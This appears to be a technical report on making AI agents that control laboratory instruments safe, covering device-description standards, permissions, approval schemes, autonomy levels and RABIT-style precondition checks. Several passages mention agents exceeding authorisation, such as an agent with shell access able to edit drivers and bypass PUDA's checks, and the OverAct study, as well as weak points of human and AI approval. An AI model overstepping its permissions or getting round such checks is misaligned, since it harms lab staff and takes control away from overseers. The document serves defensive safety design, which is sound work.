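Laboratories could describe equipment to software before Anthropic's preview, using SiLA 2, an open standard for laboratory instruments that has existed since 2018. noze found that its maintainers were still updating it in August 2026. Each instrument publishes a definition of its commands and readable properties, including the type of every input. Other software can discover the instrument on the network, call its commands and follow the progress of long operations.

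OPC UA is an older industrial standard, and an extension called LADS adapts it to laboratories. LADS describes an instrument by its functional units, the programs it can run, their results and the states it passes through.

Zhu and colleagues argue that both standards assume a client that already knows exactly which command to send. They claim that SiLA 2 cannot express physical safety limits or how hazardous a command is, and that LADS, which is based on templates, does not let software compose new procedures at runtime. They are promoting their own design, and their claim about limits seems too strong, since a SiLA 2 definition can give a number a unit, a minimum and a maximum. But a range does not show whether exceeding it would spoil a reading or start a fire. Restricting agents to templates, as LADS does, may help with safety because they cannot then invent untested sequences.

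In noze's view, the main novelty of MHS is that its descriptions are meant for a model to read and include physical constraints and safety limits. Laboratories can keep the older standards, since a new driver can wrap a SiLA 2 instrument and pass commands on to it.

### PUDA and reviewed drivers

*PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, July 2026) describes a system that connects to SiLA 2 instruments. An agent lists the available machines, looks up the commands for one of them, and writes a protocol, which is a sequence of named commands with their settings. Only driver code that people have reviewed can move the hardware, and the agent cannot rewrite that code during a run.

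PUDA generates its catalogue of commands from the driver. The catalogue lists only the functions that an engineer has made public, with their inputs and explanatory comments, so it cannot offer a command that the driver lacks. It can still be wrong about units, because a programmer may change a function from millilitres to microlitres and forget to update the comment.

Before a command reaches the hardware, PUDA checks that its name exists, that all required inputs are present, and that their types and values are allowed. Ren and colleagues say these checks do not make every command safe, and they leave each device's safety rules to its driver, interlocks, laboratory procedures and human review. They have used PUDA for handling samples, making materials and measuring devices, but they do not report how many dangerous commands it stops.

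Reviewed code might not have saved the Hein Lab's glass door, because the `open_door()` command worked but was never called. In PUDA, each driver wraps a single instrument, so the arm's driver does not automatically have access to the state of the dosing device's door. Zhu and colleagues recognise this problem in their own protocol and assign hazards that involve several instruments to a separate coordinator.

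### How much one action should do

A different way to protect the door is to stop offering the arm's movements separately. An engineer could write a single command, "dose solid", that takes a vessel and an amount of powder and carries out these steps:

1. Check that the arm holds the vessel.
2. Open the door and confirm that it is open.
3. Place the vessel inside and withdraw the arm.
4. Close the door, dispense the powder and read the balance.
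5. Open the door, collect the vessel and confirm that the gripper holds it.

An agent that uses this command cannot forget the door. Engineers can also test one fixed sequence far more thoroughly than all the orders in which an agent might combine the steps.

A command that writes any value to any setting is at the other extreme. Its safety depends almost entirely on range checks, which cannot protect the door from the arm because every position along the arm's path may be allowed. MHS is built from reads and writes, but it does not have to be used this way. If writing 10 to a setting called `dose_mg` starts the whole sequence, the write is as safe as a "dose solid" command. Safety therefore depends on how much of the sequence the driver's author builds into each named setting or command.

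Large actions make experiments less flexible. A chemist may want to add half the powder, stir, and then add the rest, or leave the vessel on the balance to see whether the powder absorbs water from the air. If "dose solid" is the only command, an agent can do neither. The agent may also get stuck if the powder jams in step 4, because it has no separate command for collecting the vessel.

PUDA uses fairly small actions. Each command does one thing, such as moving to a position or dispensing a volume, so the log shows exactly where a sequence failed. However, the agent must decide the order of the steps. A sensible compromise for most laboratories is to offer large commands for routine work and small ones, under stricter approval rules, for repairs.

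An agent limited to approved actions can still choose the wrong one. The News International's *AI electron microscope* describes TEM Agent, an assistant at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory that can only choose from an approved list of actions, which includes focusing the microscope and tilting the sample. To build a 3D image, it needed pictures of the sample at different tilts. On its first attempt, it changed the scan direction instead, and the researchers had to explain the difference. The approved list could not have prevented this mistake because both commands were on it, but a better description of the two commands might have.

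### Scripts that agents write

Agents can also create large actions of their own. While testing MHS, Anthropic watched its model Claude repeatedly adjust a laser and check with a camera how the beam had moved, until it had learned the effects. Claude then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command and no further reasoning. QuEra, a quantum computing company, ended up with a similar script that restores its lasers to the right frequency. noze considers this the most solid pattern in the early trials, because people can read a script and track its versions, which is much harder with an agent's reasoning.

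A script also removes the agent's judgement from each step. Suppose an agent writes a loop that adds 1 ml of water to an empty 20 ml vessel every two seconds until the balance shows 15 g. If the balance freezes at 9 g, the loop never ends. The vessel is full after 40 seconds, and water then runs onto the heater, even though every addition is within the pump's range. An agent that looked at each reading would probably notice that the weight had stopped rising, but the script will stop only if it includes a maximum number of additions or a check that the weight is changing.

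Before a script runs, someone should therefore work out which of the usual checks still apply.

| Check | Does it apply to each step of a script? |
|---|---|
| The driver's range for a value | Yes, if every step goes through the driver |
| The door is open before the arm enters | Only if the script, the driver or other software tests it each time |
| The agent looks at the result before continuing | No, unless the script contains an equivalent test |
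| A person approves the action | Usually not, since one approval covers the whole script |
| Emergency stop | Yes, if it acts on the hardware directly and does not wait for the script |

MHS scripts chain driver commands, so the driver's range checks presumably still apply. Anthropic has not said publicly whether anything rechecks the other conditions between steps. PUDA sends a protocol as separate commands and records each one, so its basic checks apply throughout. PUDA also lets an agent improve a driver between experiments. The resulting command joins the catalogue once someone has reviewed and validated the code and restarted the driver. A useful script could become a trusted action in the same way, after a reviewer has added the missing tests.

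This depends on keeping agents away from driver code during a run. Ren and colleagues describe the restriction as a matter of timing and procedure. In their simplest setup, the agent and the drivers run on the same computer. An agent with command-line access could then edit a driver or send signals directly to the device, bypassing all of PUDA's checks, unless the operating system prevents it.

### Limits from manuals and interviews

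The main argument for letting users and agents write device descriptions is speed. Anthropic claims that MHS cuts the work of connecting equipment from weeks or months to hours or minutes. Writing connections by hand is a burden; Zhu and colleagues note that the A-Lab's software manages 28 devices of 16 types, each of which needs a hand-coded adapter. Many useful facts are also found only in paper manuals or one technician's memory, and an agent with an imperfect description is often safer than one with none.

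However, the entries may be unchecked. The manual might be for an older model, and a technician who says "never go above 60" may be thinking of a different rotor. An agent that interviews the technician can record the answer accurately and still produce a wrong limit. Once the number is in a file of safety limits, it looks as reliable as one the manufacturer tested. Zhu and colleagues have each laboratory sign its descriptions, but a signature only proves who issued the number.

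The law may also require more checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* reports that the European Union's new Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers safety functions based on AI. It argues that a file limiting an arm's speed and angles performs a safety function, so whoever writes the file may have made a regulated safety component. For high-risk categories, the maker's own declaration of compliance would not be enough. This is a news site's reading, not a legal ruling, and it seems less likely to apply if the file only informs the agent and a certified controller limits the arm.

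Laboratories can get much of the speed without trusting every entry equally. An interview could be enough to tighten a limit, since an overly strict limit usually just leads to a refused command. Loosening a limit should require a test or the manufacturer's confirmation. Some strict limits do cause harm, however. For example, a maximum of 35 °C on the incubator would keep the cells too cold.

Each limit should also include its source and the date it was last tested. To test the incubator's maximum, someone can request 46 °C while it is empty and confirm that the driver rejects the request. They should then set it to 45 °C and measure the air inside with a separate thermometer, because if the incubator's sensor reads two degrees low, the air can reach 47 °C even though the driver enforces the correct limit.

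## Deciding which actions the agent may take

Before sending a command, the control software needs to check whether the device can carry it out, whether it is safe in the present state, and whether someone has authorised this agent to send it. For example, a tested limit of 45 °C shows which temperatures the incubator will accept, but not whether a particular agent should be changing the temperature at all.

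Suppose that at midnight an agent proposes to switch off the empty incubator on the example bench to save power. The command passes the first two tests, because the incubator accepts it and there are no cells inside to harm. It fails the third because the agent does not have permission from the biologist using the incubator. She has withheld it because she plans to load cells at eight in the morning, and the incubator takes hours to settle at the right temperature.

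A safety check might also catch the problem if the state record included her plans, but in practice no record covers everyone's plans. A permission leaves the decision with the person who knows them.

### The parts of a permission

A permission for the dosing device might have these parts.

| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The overnight screening agent | Any agent on the network can use the permission |
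| Device | Dosing device 1 | The agent doses from a device that holds a different powder |
| Action | Dose powder | The agent also recalibrates the balance |
| Parameter range | 1 to 10 mg per dose | One command empties the device |
| Budget | 20 doses in total | Many small doses empty the device |
| Time | Until 08:00 tomorrow | The permission still works next month, with a new powder |
| Who can revoke it | Any chemist on duty | Someone who notices a problem has to find the person who gave the permission |

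Deciding which actions an agent may take gets more complicated when it hands work to other agents. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends never giving a helper agent more authority than its subtask needs. An analysis system at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility near Chicago, applies this idea by dividing 60 tools among five specialist agents. The agent that controls motors has no tools that can overwrite files.

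A permission can also become outdated before it expires. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* recommends tying each approval to a specific target and change, and checking it again just before execution. Even if an agent correctly remembers that a chemist agreed to 80 °C yesterday, it should not treat that as approval for today, when the vessel may hold something else.

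### Allow-lists and lists of forbidden actions

An allow-list names the actions an agent may take, and software blocks everything else. A list of forbidden actions lets through anything its author did not think of. If a laboratory only forbids switching off the incubator, an agent can still set it to 45 °C, which would also kill the cells.

Listing the permitted actions matters more as the equipment gets larger. The particle accelerator at the Advanced Photon Source has a single control system with a few million channels, which are named values that software can read or set. Nobody could list all the dangerous ones. Agents there mostly read data. When they try to set a channel, software checks the command against a list of allowed channels and a limit for each.

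*Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* also recommends a gateway between the agent's computer and the control system. The gateway is read-only by default and opens specific channels for writing only when a workflow needs them. Because the gateway runs separately from the agent, changes to the agent's code cannot open more channels.

An allow-list can also fail if an entry permits almost everything, such as "write any setting", or lets an agent extend its own permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes agents that run scientific computing workflows. These agents can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but need confirmation to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, partly because a change to an agent's own configuration could loosen its permissions.

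A strict list of permitted actions also blocks useful work. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that researchers should judge a permission system by its wrongful refusals, its delays and the burden it puts on users, as well as the attacks it prevents. These problems also affect safety indirectly. For example, a scientist who has to wait a week for every new entry on the list will be tempted to ask for a very broad one.

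A list of forbidden actions can still be useful as a second layer. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (Cai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that connects agents to physics instruments. The software first limits which classes of tool the agent can see, much as PUDA limits agents to reviewed driver commands. A separate scanner then blocks code that matches known ways of running arbitrary programs or escaping into the file system.

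### Rules in prompts and rules in software

The easiest way to set a permission is to write it in the agent's instructions. One prompt in *OverAct* (2026), a study of agents that do more than users authorised, includes the sentence "You may ONLY use the following tools for this request." A capable model will probably comply most of the time, but if it misreads or loses track of the rule, nothing blocks a forbidden command. Authorisation errors were still widespread among deployed coding agents in August 2026, even with frontier models, according to *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026).

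The software check also has to be placed where the agent's commands cannot bypass it. BAIT MCP, a tool server for instruments at the Advanced Photon Source, changes a device's setting as soon as an agent calls `set_device`. Its developers deliberately left human approval to the program where the operator talks to the agent, because approval steps in each server could become inconsistent and the operator might not see them.

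That is a reasonable division of work, but if someone connects a program with no approval step, the agent will move hardware without review. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* acknowledges this risk and recommends that the services that carry out commands enforce the conditions of an approval themselves. A server that rejected every command without a valid approval would remove the risk, but it would take some extra engineering.

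### The Toronto campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, a University of Toronto study dated 20 November 2026, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues tested permissions on a real instrument. They let an agent choose which samples to measure by liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry, which separates a mixture and identifies its molecules by mass. The samples came from a search for the best way to make an organic dye. People had prepared them by hand in 28 small wells, covering six chemical systems at four strengths each, plus four controls.

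The agent drafted limits for the whole series of measurements, covering the objective, the measure of success, the instrument method, the injection volume, the permitted wells and a maximum of 20 injections. A researcher approved these limits once and separately turned on a switch labelled "Agent execution". The agent could then submit and interpret measurements without asking again. At one point it worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

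Software checked each request in two main places. On the laboratory server, the program running the agent compared the request with the approved limits and checked the execution switch and the emergency stop. On the instrument's computer, a second program checked that the method was on an approved list, the queue had room and no other session was using the instrument.

The agent made 465 tool calls in the main campaign workspace, and the checks refused or deferred 12 requests.

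| Reason | Requests | Where the check ran |
|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 | Agent process |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Agent process |
| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Agent process |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Agent process |
| Another session had claimed the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer |
| The instrument's queue was full | 1 | Instrument computer |

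Ten of the 12 refused requests were attempts to submit wells. The agent successfully submitted 31 injections, so there was about one refusal for every three injections that went through. The 12 refusals are only 2.6% of the tool calls, but most of those calls presumably just read or analysed data.

Only the refusal in the first row concerns authority. The agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had turned on execution, and after the refusal it posted the request for the researcher to review. The other 11 refusals mostly prevented duplicate work and conflicts over the instrument. The checks never had to block an unapproved method or an injection over the limit, so the physical campaign provides little evidence of how well those two checks work.

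About 20 minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit went into the campaign record without going through the approval step. This did no harm, because the researcher wanted the change and the campaign used only 20 injections. But the software enforces whatever limit is in the record, so any person or program with access to edit the record could loosen the permission.

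The injection limit also did not count 11 single injections that the agent had submitted under the general execution switch before the researcher approved the campaign. A limit meant to protect a scarce sample should count every injection from it, however it was requested.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody used the emergency stop during the campaign. It is designed to block new submissions and keep the agent from resuming when results arrive. An injection that is already running continues to the end, which makes sense for a measurement that takes a few minutes. On the example bench, a stop that worked this way would leave the heater on. Revoking an agent's permission and stopping the equipment should therefore be separate controls, and both should be tested.

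The agent found that potassium permanganate produced far more dye than the other systems, and a separate analysis of the same measurements gave the same result. Liu and colleagues then replayed the stored data in 23 simulated campaigns with different injection limits. The agent typically reached the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But when the limit was 28, enough for every well, it went through the plate in sequence and didn't reach the best one until injection 21. That was a single run, but it suggests that a high limit can make an agent search less efficiently.

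### How much one approval should cover

*From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, May 2026) introduced the EOS agent, which asks for approval much more often. The agent has more than 40 tools for designing experiments, running them and controlling devices. Tools that only read information run automatically, but a scientist must approve every operation that changes something.

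So far the developers have tested the agent only in simulated laboratories, where 97% of the 65 protocols it wrote needed no correction. In one of the two failures, the agent left out the step that fetches a beaker before mixing colours. An attentive reviewer could catch a mistake like this, but someone who had already checked dozens of requests that day could easily miss it.

There is some evidence that people approve requests routinely. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* reports that Anthropic found users accepted about 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been fine, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless. The users were also working with coding agents, and scientists may pay more attention to a command that could break a microscope. Anthropic responded with a mode in which other AI models make the approval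 decisions. In a test, these models missed about nine (17%) of 52 actions that went too far.

Operators can also approve a whole plan at once. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulcal, 2025) describes software in which an agent writes out every step before it calls any tool. Operators can then approve, edit or reject individual steps, and they can notice a missing step more easily than when requests arrive one at a time. The software runs at the Advanced Light Source, a particle accelerator in Berkeley that produces X-rays, where a human must approve every step that controls the machine.

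In one test there, the agent moved a set of magnets through 30 positions and back, waiting five seconds at each position and then measuring the beam for about one second. The sweep involved about 60 movements and took roughly six minutes. If an operator had spent ten seconds approving each movement, the approvals would have added ten minutes.

However, a plan may not include every number. For this test, the agent had to look up the range of positions in old records before it could write the script that moved the magnets. Someone who saw only the original plan would approve the sweep without seeing its limits. *Osprey* can therefore pause again to show the generated code before it runs.

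Operators can also turn plan approval off, so the protection depends on local rules. Cai and colleagues also require consent for each instrument command in real laboratories, but they granted it automatically for 1,850 benchmark runs. This was harmless because the instruments were virtual, whereas the same setting on real equipment would remove the human check.

| What a person approves | Example | Main drawback | What one approval can release |
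|---|---|---|---|
| Every action that changes something | EOS agent | Work waits for a person, who may stop reading the requests | One operation, large or small |
| A whole plan | *Osprey* | Some values may be unknown when the person approves it | Every step in the plan |
| A bounded campaign | Toronto agent | Nobody reviews the individual choices | Any permitted actions, up to the budget |

The first row can be less cautious than it sounds. The EOS agent can submit a whole optimisation campaign, which presumably counts as one operation, so a single click could start many experiments.

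The best option depends mainly on the worst outcome that the limits allow. In Toronto, one approval covered 20 injections of 0.2 µl each. Even if the agent had chosen every well badly, it would have used 4 µl of liquid and wasted some hours of instrument time. Asking for approval for each injection would have been worse, because the work would have stopped overnight until someone woke up.

Approving 20 heating steps on the example bench would be much riskier, because the first mistake could start a fire. A sensible policy for most laboratories is to approve low-risk measurements as a campaign and ask separately about actions that could cause serious or irreversible harm. This also keeps prompts few enough for people to read. *PegasusAI Studio* takes a similar approach to computing work. Its agents always ask before submitting a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine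 commands.

### When to allow more autonomy

*Safe-SDL* proposes six levels of autonomy for laboratories. At level 0, people do the work and the AI only gives advice. At level 1, a person approves each step, and at level 2, the agent acts while a person watches continuously. At level 3, the agent works alone within strict limits, with a person on standby. Level 4 requires only periodic oversight. Level 5 removes human involvement, and *Safe-SDL* treats it as a theoretical endpoint that present systems cannot reach.

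A whole laboratory rarely fits one level. For example, the Toronto agent worked at roughly level 3 when it chose measurements, but it did not prepare samples. Setting a level for each kind of action is more useful. *PegasusAI Studio* does this with three levels: in "assist" the agent only makes suggestions, in "approve" it needs confirmation for important changes, and in "autopilot" it acts without asking. Its developers have not yet moved any kind of action to autopilot.

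According to *Safe-SDL*, a system should move from level 2 to level 3 only after it has run without incidents, typically for hundreds of successful operations. It should drop back automatically after an incident, and move up again only once people have found and fixed the cause.

Hundreds of clean runs are weaker evidence than they may appear. Suppose each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

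(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

After 300 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or about 1%. A laboratory that does 50 runs a day could still have a failure every two days. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would need 30,000 clean runs, which would take 600 days. A single failure among the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

Whether a 1% bound is good enough depends on the failure. It might be acceptable for a failed measurement that someone can repeat, but it would be far too high for a fire.

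The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. If 300 transfers share three plates, the same reagents and the same calibration, they may provide little more evidence than three separate runs. The Toronto study is one campaign, and even if it counts as a clean run, one success only rules out failure rates above 95%. (This figure comes from the full formula, because the 3/*n* shortcut doesn't work for such small numbers.)

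A person may also have prevented the failures. Suppose a reviewer blocks a dangerous request in 6 out of 300 runs. The laboratory has no incidents, but the agent working alone would have made a dangerous mistake in 2% of the runs. Before removing the reviewer, the laboratory should look at the refused requests as well as the accidents. The Toronto system logs the calls, arguments and results needed to do this.

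A clean record also becomes less relevant when the laboratory changes the model, the tools or the type of experiment. Developers release new models so often that a laboratory may never complete 30,000 runs with the same one. This makes enforced limits more valuable, because a working limit holds for any model. Staff can also test limits instead of waiting for an accident. For example, they could press the emergency stop while the instrument is measuring plain solvent and confirm that the instrument does not start the next injection.

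## Checking what an action needs and predicting what it changes

An agent with permission to use the dosing device can still drive the arm into the device's closed door. To prevent this, software needs a description of what each action requires and what it changes. The software can then check a list of commands before sending any of them and find the first one that should not start.

In the notation introduced earlier, the software starts from a state *s* and an action *a* and tests the precondition first:

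next(*s*, *a*) = eff(*a*, *s*) if pre(*a*, *s*) is true; otherwise, refuse the command

The software should check what an action needs before predicting what it changes, because the prediction assumes that the action works as intended. For example, the predicted effect of carrying a vessel into the dosing device is that the vessel is inside. That prediction would be wrong if the door were closed, so the software should check that the door is open before making it.

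### Dosing a vessel, step by step

The table below follows the order of steps in Systopia's *Robotic Arm Testbed*, which describes the mock-up of the Hein Lab. The last four columns give the state after each step.

| Step | Command | What it needs | Door | Arm | Vessel | Powder in vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (Start) | | Closed | Outside | In gripper | 0 mg |
| 1 | Open door | Arm outside | Open | Outside | In gripper | 0 mg |
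| 2 | Carry vessel in | Door open; vessel in gripper; device empty | Open | Inside | In gripper | 0 mg |
| 3 | Put vessel down | Arm inside; vessel in gripper | Open | Inside | In device | 0 mg |
| 4 | Withdraw arm | Arm inside; door open | Open | Outside | In device | 0 mg |
| 5 | Close door | Arm outside | Closed | Outside | In device | 0 mg |
| 6 | Dose 8 mg | Door closed; vessel in device | Closed | Outside | In device | 8 mg |

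Now suppose the programmer leaves out "open door", as happened at the Hein Lab.

| Step | Command | What it needs | Recorded state | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (Missing) | | Door closed | |
| 2 | Carry vessel in | Door open | Door closed | Refused |
| 3–6 | (Not sent) | | | |

The check fails at step 2, before the arm moves.

The same table covers the other mistake from the Hein Lab, where the arm fails to collect the filled vial. The check again fails at step 2, but one cycle later, because the device is not empty. "Device empty" has to be checked at step 2 because by step 3, where the arm puts the vessel down, the new vessel would already have hit the old one on its way in.

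Software can run these checks on the whole script in advance, which finds a missing line before the experiment has used any powder. It can also run them on each command just before it is sent, when the checks can take account of new readings. Both methods use the same descriptions, so a laboratory can do both.

### STRIPS and Hoare's triples

*STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970) described actions this way in a problem-solving program for a robot that moved around and rearranged objects. The program stored the world as a set of logical statements. Each action had a name, a precondition and two lists: an *add list* of facts that became true and a *delete list* of facts that might no longer be true. For example, opening the door adds "door open" and deletes "door closed". The program searched for a sequence of actions that would reach a goal.

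The program could start an action only if it could prove the action's precondition from the stored statements, which is a cautious way to treat missing information. If a jolt leaves the door's position uncertain, the program can delete "door open" without adding "door closed". The arm then cannot enter, because the program cannot prove that the door is open. Many later planning programs instead treat any missing fact as false. That is just as safe for "door open", but a rule that requires nobody to be within reach of the arm would pass whenever nobody had recorded a person there.

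In *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, Hoare (1969) applied a similar idea to software. He wrote *P* {*Q*} *R* to mean that if *P* is true before program *Q* starts, *R* will be true when it finishes. Two programs can run one after the other if the result of the first is what the second needs. The arm needs the door to be open before it can carry the vessel in, and step 1 opens it, so deleting step 1 leaves that condition unmet.

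Hoare noted two limits of his method that matter more in a laboratory than in a computer. His notation describes a program's result only if the program finishes, and a blocked pump may never finish. His rules also assume that evaluating an expression changes nothing else, but a laboratory measurement can have side effects. For example, opening an incubator to look at the cells also cools them.

### The frame problem

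A person would conclude that the door is still open when the arm withdraws at step 4, since nobody has closed it. A formula that describes only the arm's movement does not imply this. In the situation calculus, a logic from the 1960s in which each action leads from one situation to the next, whoever wrote the formulas had to add a separate one stating that if the door was open before the arm moved, it is open afterwards.

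The frame problem is the need to write out everything that an action does *not* change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* puts the number of extra formulae at almost *M* × *N* for *M* actions and *N* properties. A bench with 40 actions and 200 recorded facts would need nearly 8,000 extra formulae.

STRIPS avoids this by listing only what changes and assuming that everything else stays the same. A modern program can do this in about one line of code, which copies the old state and then updates the listed entries. Researchers have since found ways to express the assumption in formal logic too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

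For laboratory software, the remaining difficulty is that the assumption is sometimes false. One reason is that actions have indirect effects. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, and a spoon resting in the cup moves too. Similarly, moving a vessel to the heater also moves the powder inside it. If the software stores the powder's location separately and the action's description mentions only the vessel, the record will still show the heat-sensitive powder safely in the dosing device when it is actually at the heater.

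Nilsson and Fikes treated a few facts as basic and tied every other fact to the basic ones it depends on. If the software stores "the powder is in vessel 7" and "vessel 7 is on the heater", it can work out where the powder is whenever a check requires its location, so nobody has to update that location separately.

The assumption also fails when something changes without a command, for example when a door with a weak hinge swings shut while the arm is on its way. No action's list of effects can include such a change.

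A related problem is that no list of preconditions is complete. Even with the door open, the arm can't enter the device safely if someone has left a spatula inside, the gripper has worked loose or the power fails. Engineers have to decide which conditions are worth writing down.

### How RABIT works

RABIT, a tool Wattoo and colleagues built for the Hein Lab, is the clearest laboratory test of this approach. It sorts equipment into four types: containers, robot arms, dosing systems, and "action devices", such as heaters and shakers, which are either active or inactive. Each type has its own state variables and actions. Someone who adds a second hotplate can declare it an action device, and the existing rules will apply to it.

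The researchers took their rules from three months of recorded commands, the checks already in the laboratory's scripts, and conversations with the chemists. Where the recordings conflicted with what the chemists said, the researchers followed the chemists, which seems wise because a recording only shows what people usually do. They ended up with eleven general rules, which should apply in most laboratories.

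| Subject | General rules |
|---|---|
| Doors | The arm may not enter through a closed door. A door may not close while the arm is inside. A device with a door may start only when the door is closed, and the door must stay closed while the device runs. |
| Arms | The arm may move only to a free location. It may pick something up only if it holds nothing. |
| Containers | An action device needs a container inside it, and the container may not be empty. Neither container may have a stopper on during a transfer. The source must hold something, and the destination must have room. |
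| Limits | A setting such as temperature or stirring speed may not exceed its threshold. |

Four more rules are specific to the Hein Lab. One allows liquid into a container only if it already holds a solid. The other three allow a container into the centrifuge only if it holds both a solid and a liquid, it has a stopper on, and a red dot on the centrifuge faces north.

RABIT intercepts commands from the experiment script and runs the following loop.

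1. Read the state of all devices.
2. Check the next command's preconditions against that state.
3. If the command moves an arm, check the path for collisions in a simulator. Without a simulator, check only that the destination is free.
4. Predict the state after the command.
5. Execute the command.
6. Read the state of all devices again and compare it with the prediction.
7. Keep the measured state as the starting point for the next command.

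A failed check at step 2, 3 or 6 stops the experiment, which is not always the safest response.

The comparison in step 6 can detect that a door did not open when commanded, a failure that no check on the command could find. Step 7 prevents small errors from building up over a long run, as they do in a record based only on commands. Both steps are limited to what the devices can report.

The checks add about 0.03 seconds to each command, or 1.5%. With the simulator, they add about two seconds and more than double the running time, mainly because the simulator starts its graphical display for every check. The team planned to bypass the display in normal use.

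### Sixteen unsafe programs

Wattoo and colleagues first broke each rule on purpose, and RABIT caught every violation. This mostly shows that they had programmed the rules correctly.

In a harder test, a collaborator edited the experiment scripts as an inexperienced programmer might, deleting commands, reordering them or entering wrong coordinates. The collaborator made 16 potentially unsafe changes. RABIT detected 8 of them at first (50%), 12 after the researchers modified it (75%), and 13 with the simulator added (81%). It raised no false alarms during the tests.

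The modified version did best on the most expensive mistakes.

| Worst likely damage | Changes | Detected after modification |
|---|---|---|
| Wasted chemicals | 3 | 1 |
| Broken glassware | 1 | 1 |
| Arm hits its platform, a wall or a vial rack | 6 | 4 |
| Broken laboratory equipment | 6 | 6 |

Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating these rates as RABIT's chance of detecting unsafe behaviour in practice, because they do not know whether the 16 changes resemble the mistakes people make in ordinary work.

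The first result, 8 out of 16, is probably the best guide to how well such a tool detects mistakes its developers have not seen. The later figures include changes that RABIT missed at first and that the researchers then modified it to catch. Even if the 16 changes were a random sample of real mistakes, 8 detections would be compatible with a true detection rate between about 25% and 75%. The collaborator also had no access to the equipment, so the test did not include anyone moving a vial or closing a door by hand.

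### What the model left out

The misses are more informative than the rates, because each one points to something specific that RABIT's model did not contain.

In one change, the programmer sent a robot arm to a spot near the vial rack where a second arm was already waiting, and they collided. The two arms came from different makers and each measured positions from its own origin, so RABIT could not compare their positions directly. The researchers tried converting both arms' positions to a common coordinate system, but the results were off by 3 cm on average. A safety margin larger than that would keep one arm away from much of the rack whenever the other was near it.

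They settled for keeping the arms apart. Either one arm moves while the other stays still in a known position and RABIT treats the still arm as a solid box, or a software wall keeps each arm in its own part of the bench. The first option is slower and the second gives each arm less room, but neither needs accurate shared coordinates.

Another change removed the pick-up command, which left the gripper empty. The model had a variable for whether the arm was holding something, but no sensor reading to set it. Keeping track of the commands already run might have caught this mistake without a sensor, just as liquid-handling software raises an error when a script never collected a tip. It would not have helped if the arm had reached for a vial and missed.

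A third change lowered the height at which the arm picks up and places vials from 0.10 to 0.08 in the script's coordinates. RABIT raised an alarm when the gripper was empty, but when it held a vial, the vial hit the platform first and broke. Picking up a vial makes the arm longer, but the action's description left out this *effect* and changed only the variable for holding something. Once the researchers added the change in shape, RABIT caught these collisions.

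The last error RABIT missed was a command to move one of the arms to a position so high that the arm could not calculate how to reach it. The arm ignored the command without reporting an error. Suppose a script sends the arm from A to C by way of B to go around a piece of equipment. If a typing mistake puts B out of reach, the arm skips it and goes straight from A to C, hitting the equipment. RABIT compares predicted and measured states, which should catch a move that never happened, so it evidently did not compare the arm's exact position. The simulator did catch the resulting collision when the researchers replayed the script. The other arm in the tests is much safer in this situation because it stops with an error when it cannot reach a position.

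### The cost of writing the model

One chemist at the Hein Lab tried setting up RABIT for a real experimental platform. After half an hour of training, the chemist spent about three hours entering the devices and one local rule. The researchers then spent about four hours debugging the entries before the first experiment could run. The chemist said the setup would have been impossible without help, but expected maintenance to be fairly simple.

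One of the errors was an incorrect minus sign in a location. If nobody noticed such an error for a device 20 cm to the right of the arm, the software would guard an empty space 20 cm to the left and leave the device unprotected. Wattoo and colleagues suggest that a stricter file format could have prevented the error.

The chemist also had to simplify the platform to fit the model. RABIT treated every device as a box, although a centrifuge is closer to a hemisphere, and allowed only one command for each action, although the laboratory had two ways to dose liquid. When the researchers visited a second laboratory at the same university, they could fit most of its equipment into the four types, but not devices that had two doors or did several things at once.

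Seven hours is not much for a platform that runs for years, but self-driving laboratories change their equipment often, and each change can make part of the model wrong.

### Actions that take time

RABIT treats each command as a single step from one state to the next. This suits a door better than a heater, which takes time to have its effect. A rule such as "the door must stay closed while the device runs" has to hold throughout the action.

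The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a descendant of STRIPS and the usual format for planning software, can express this. *PDDL2.1* (2011) sets out *durative actions*, which have a duration and can have conditions at the start, at the end and throughout. If dosing takes 30 seconds, a description might look like this:

```
(:durative-action dose
 :parameters (?v - vessel)
 :duration (= ?duration 30)
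 :condition (and (at start (in-device ?v))
                 (at start (door-closed))
                 (over all (door-closed))
                 (at end   (door-closed)))
 :effect (at end (dosed ?v)))
```

The door condition appears three times because "over all" leaves out the first and last instants of the action, as *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019) explains. With only the "over all" line, a plan could have the door open at the exact moment dosing ends, when the last grains may still be falling.

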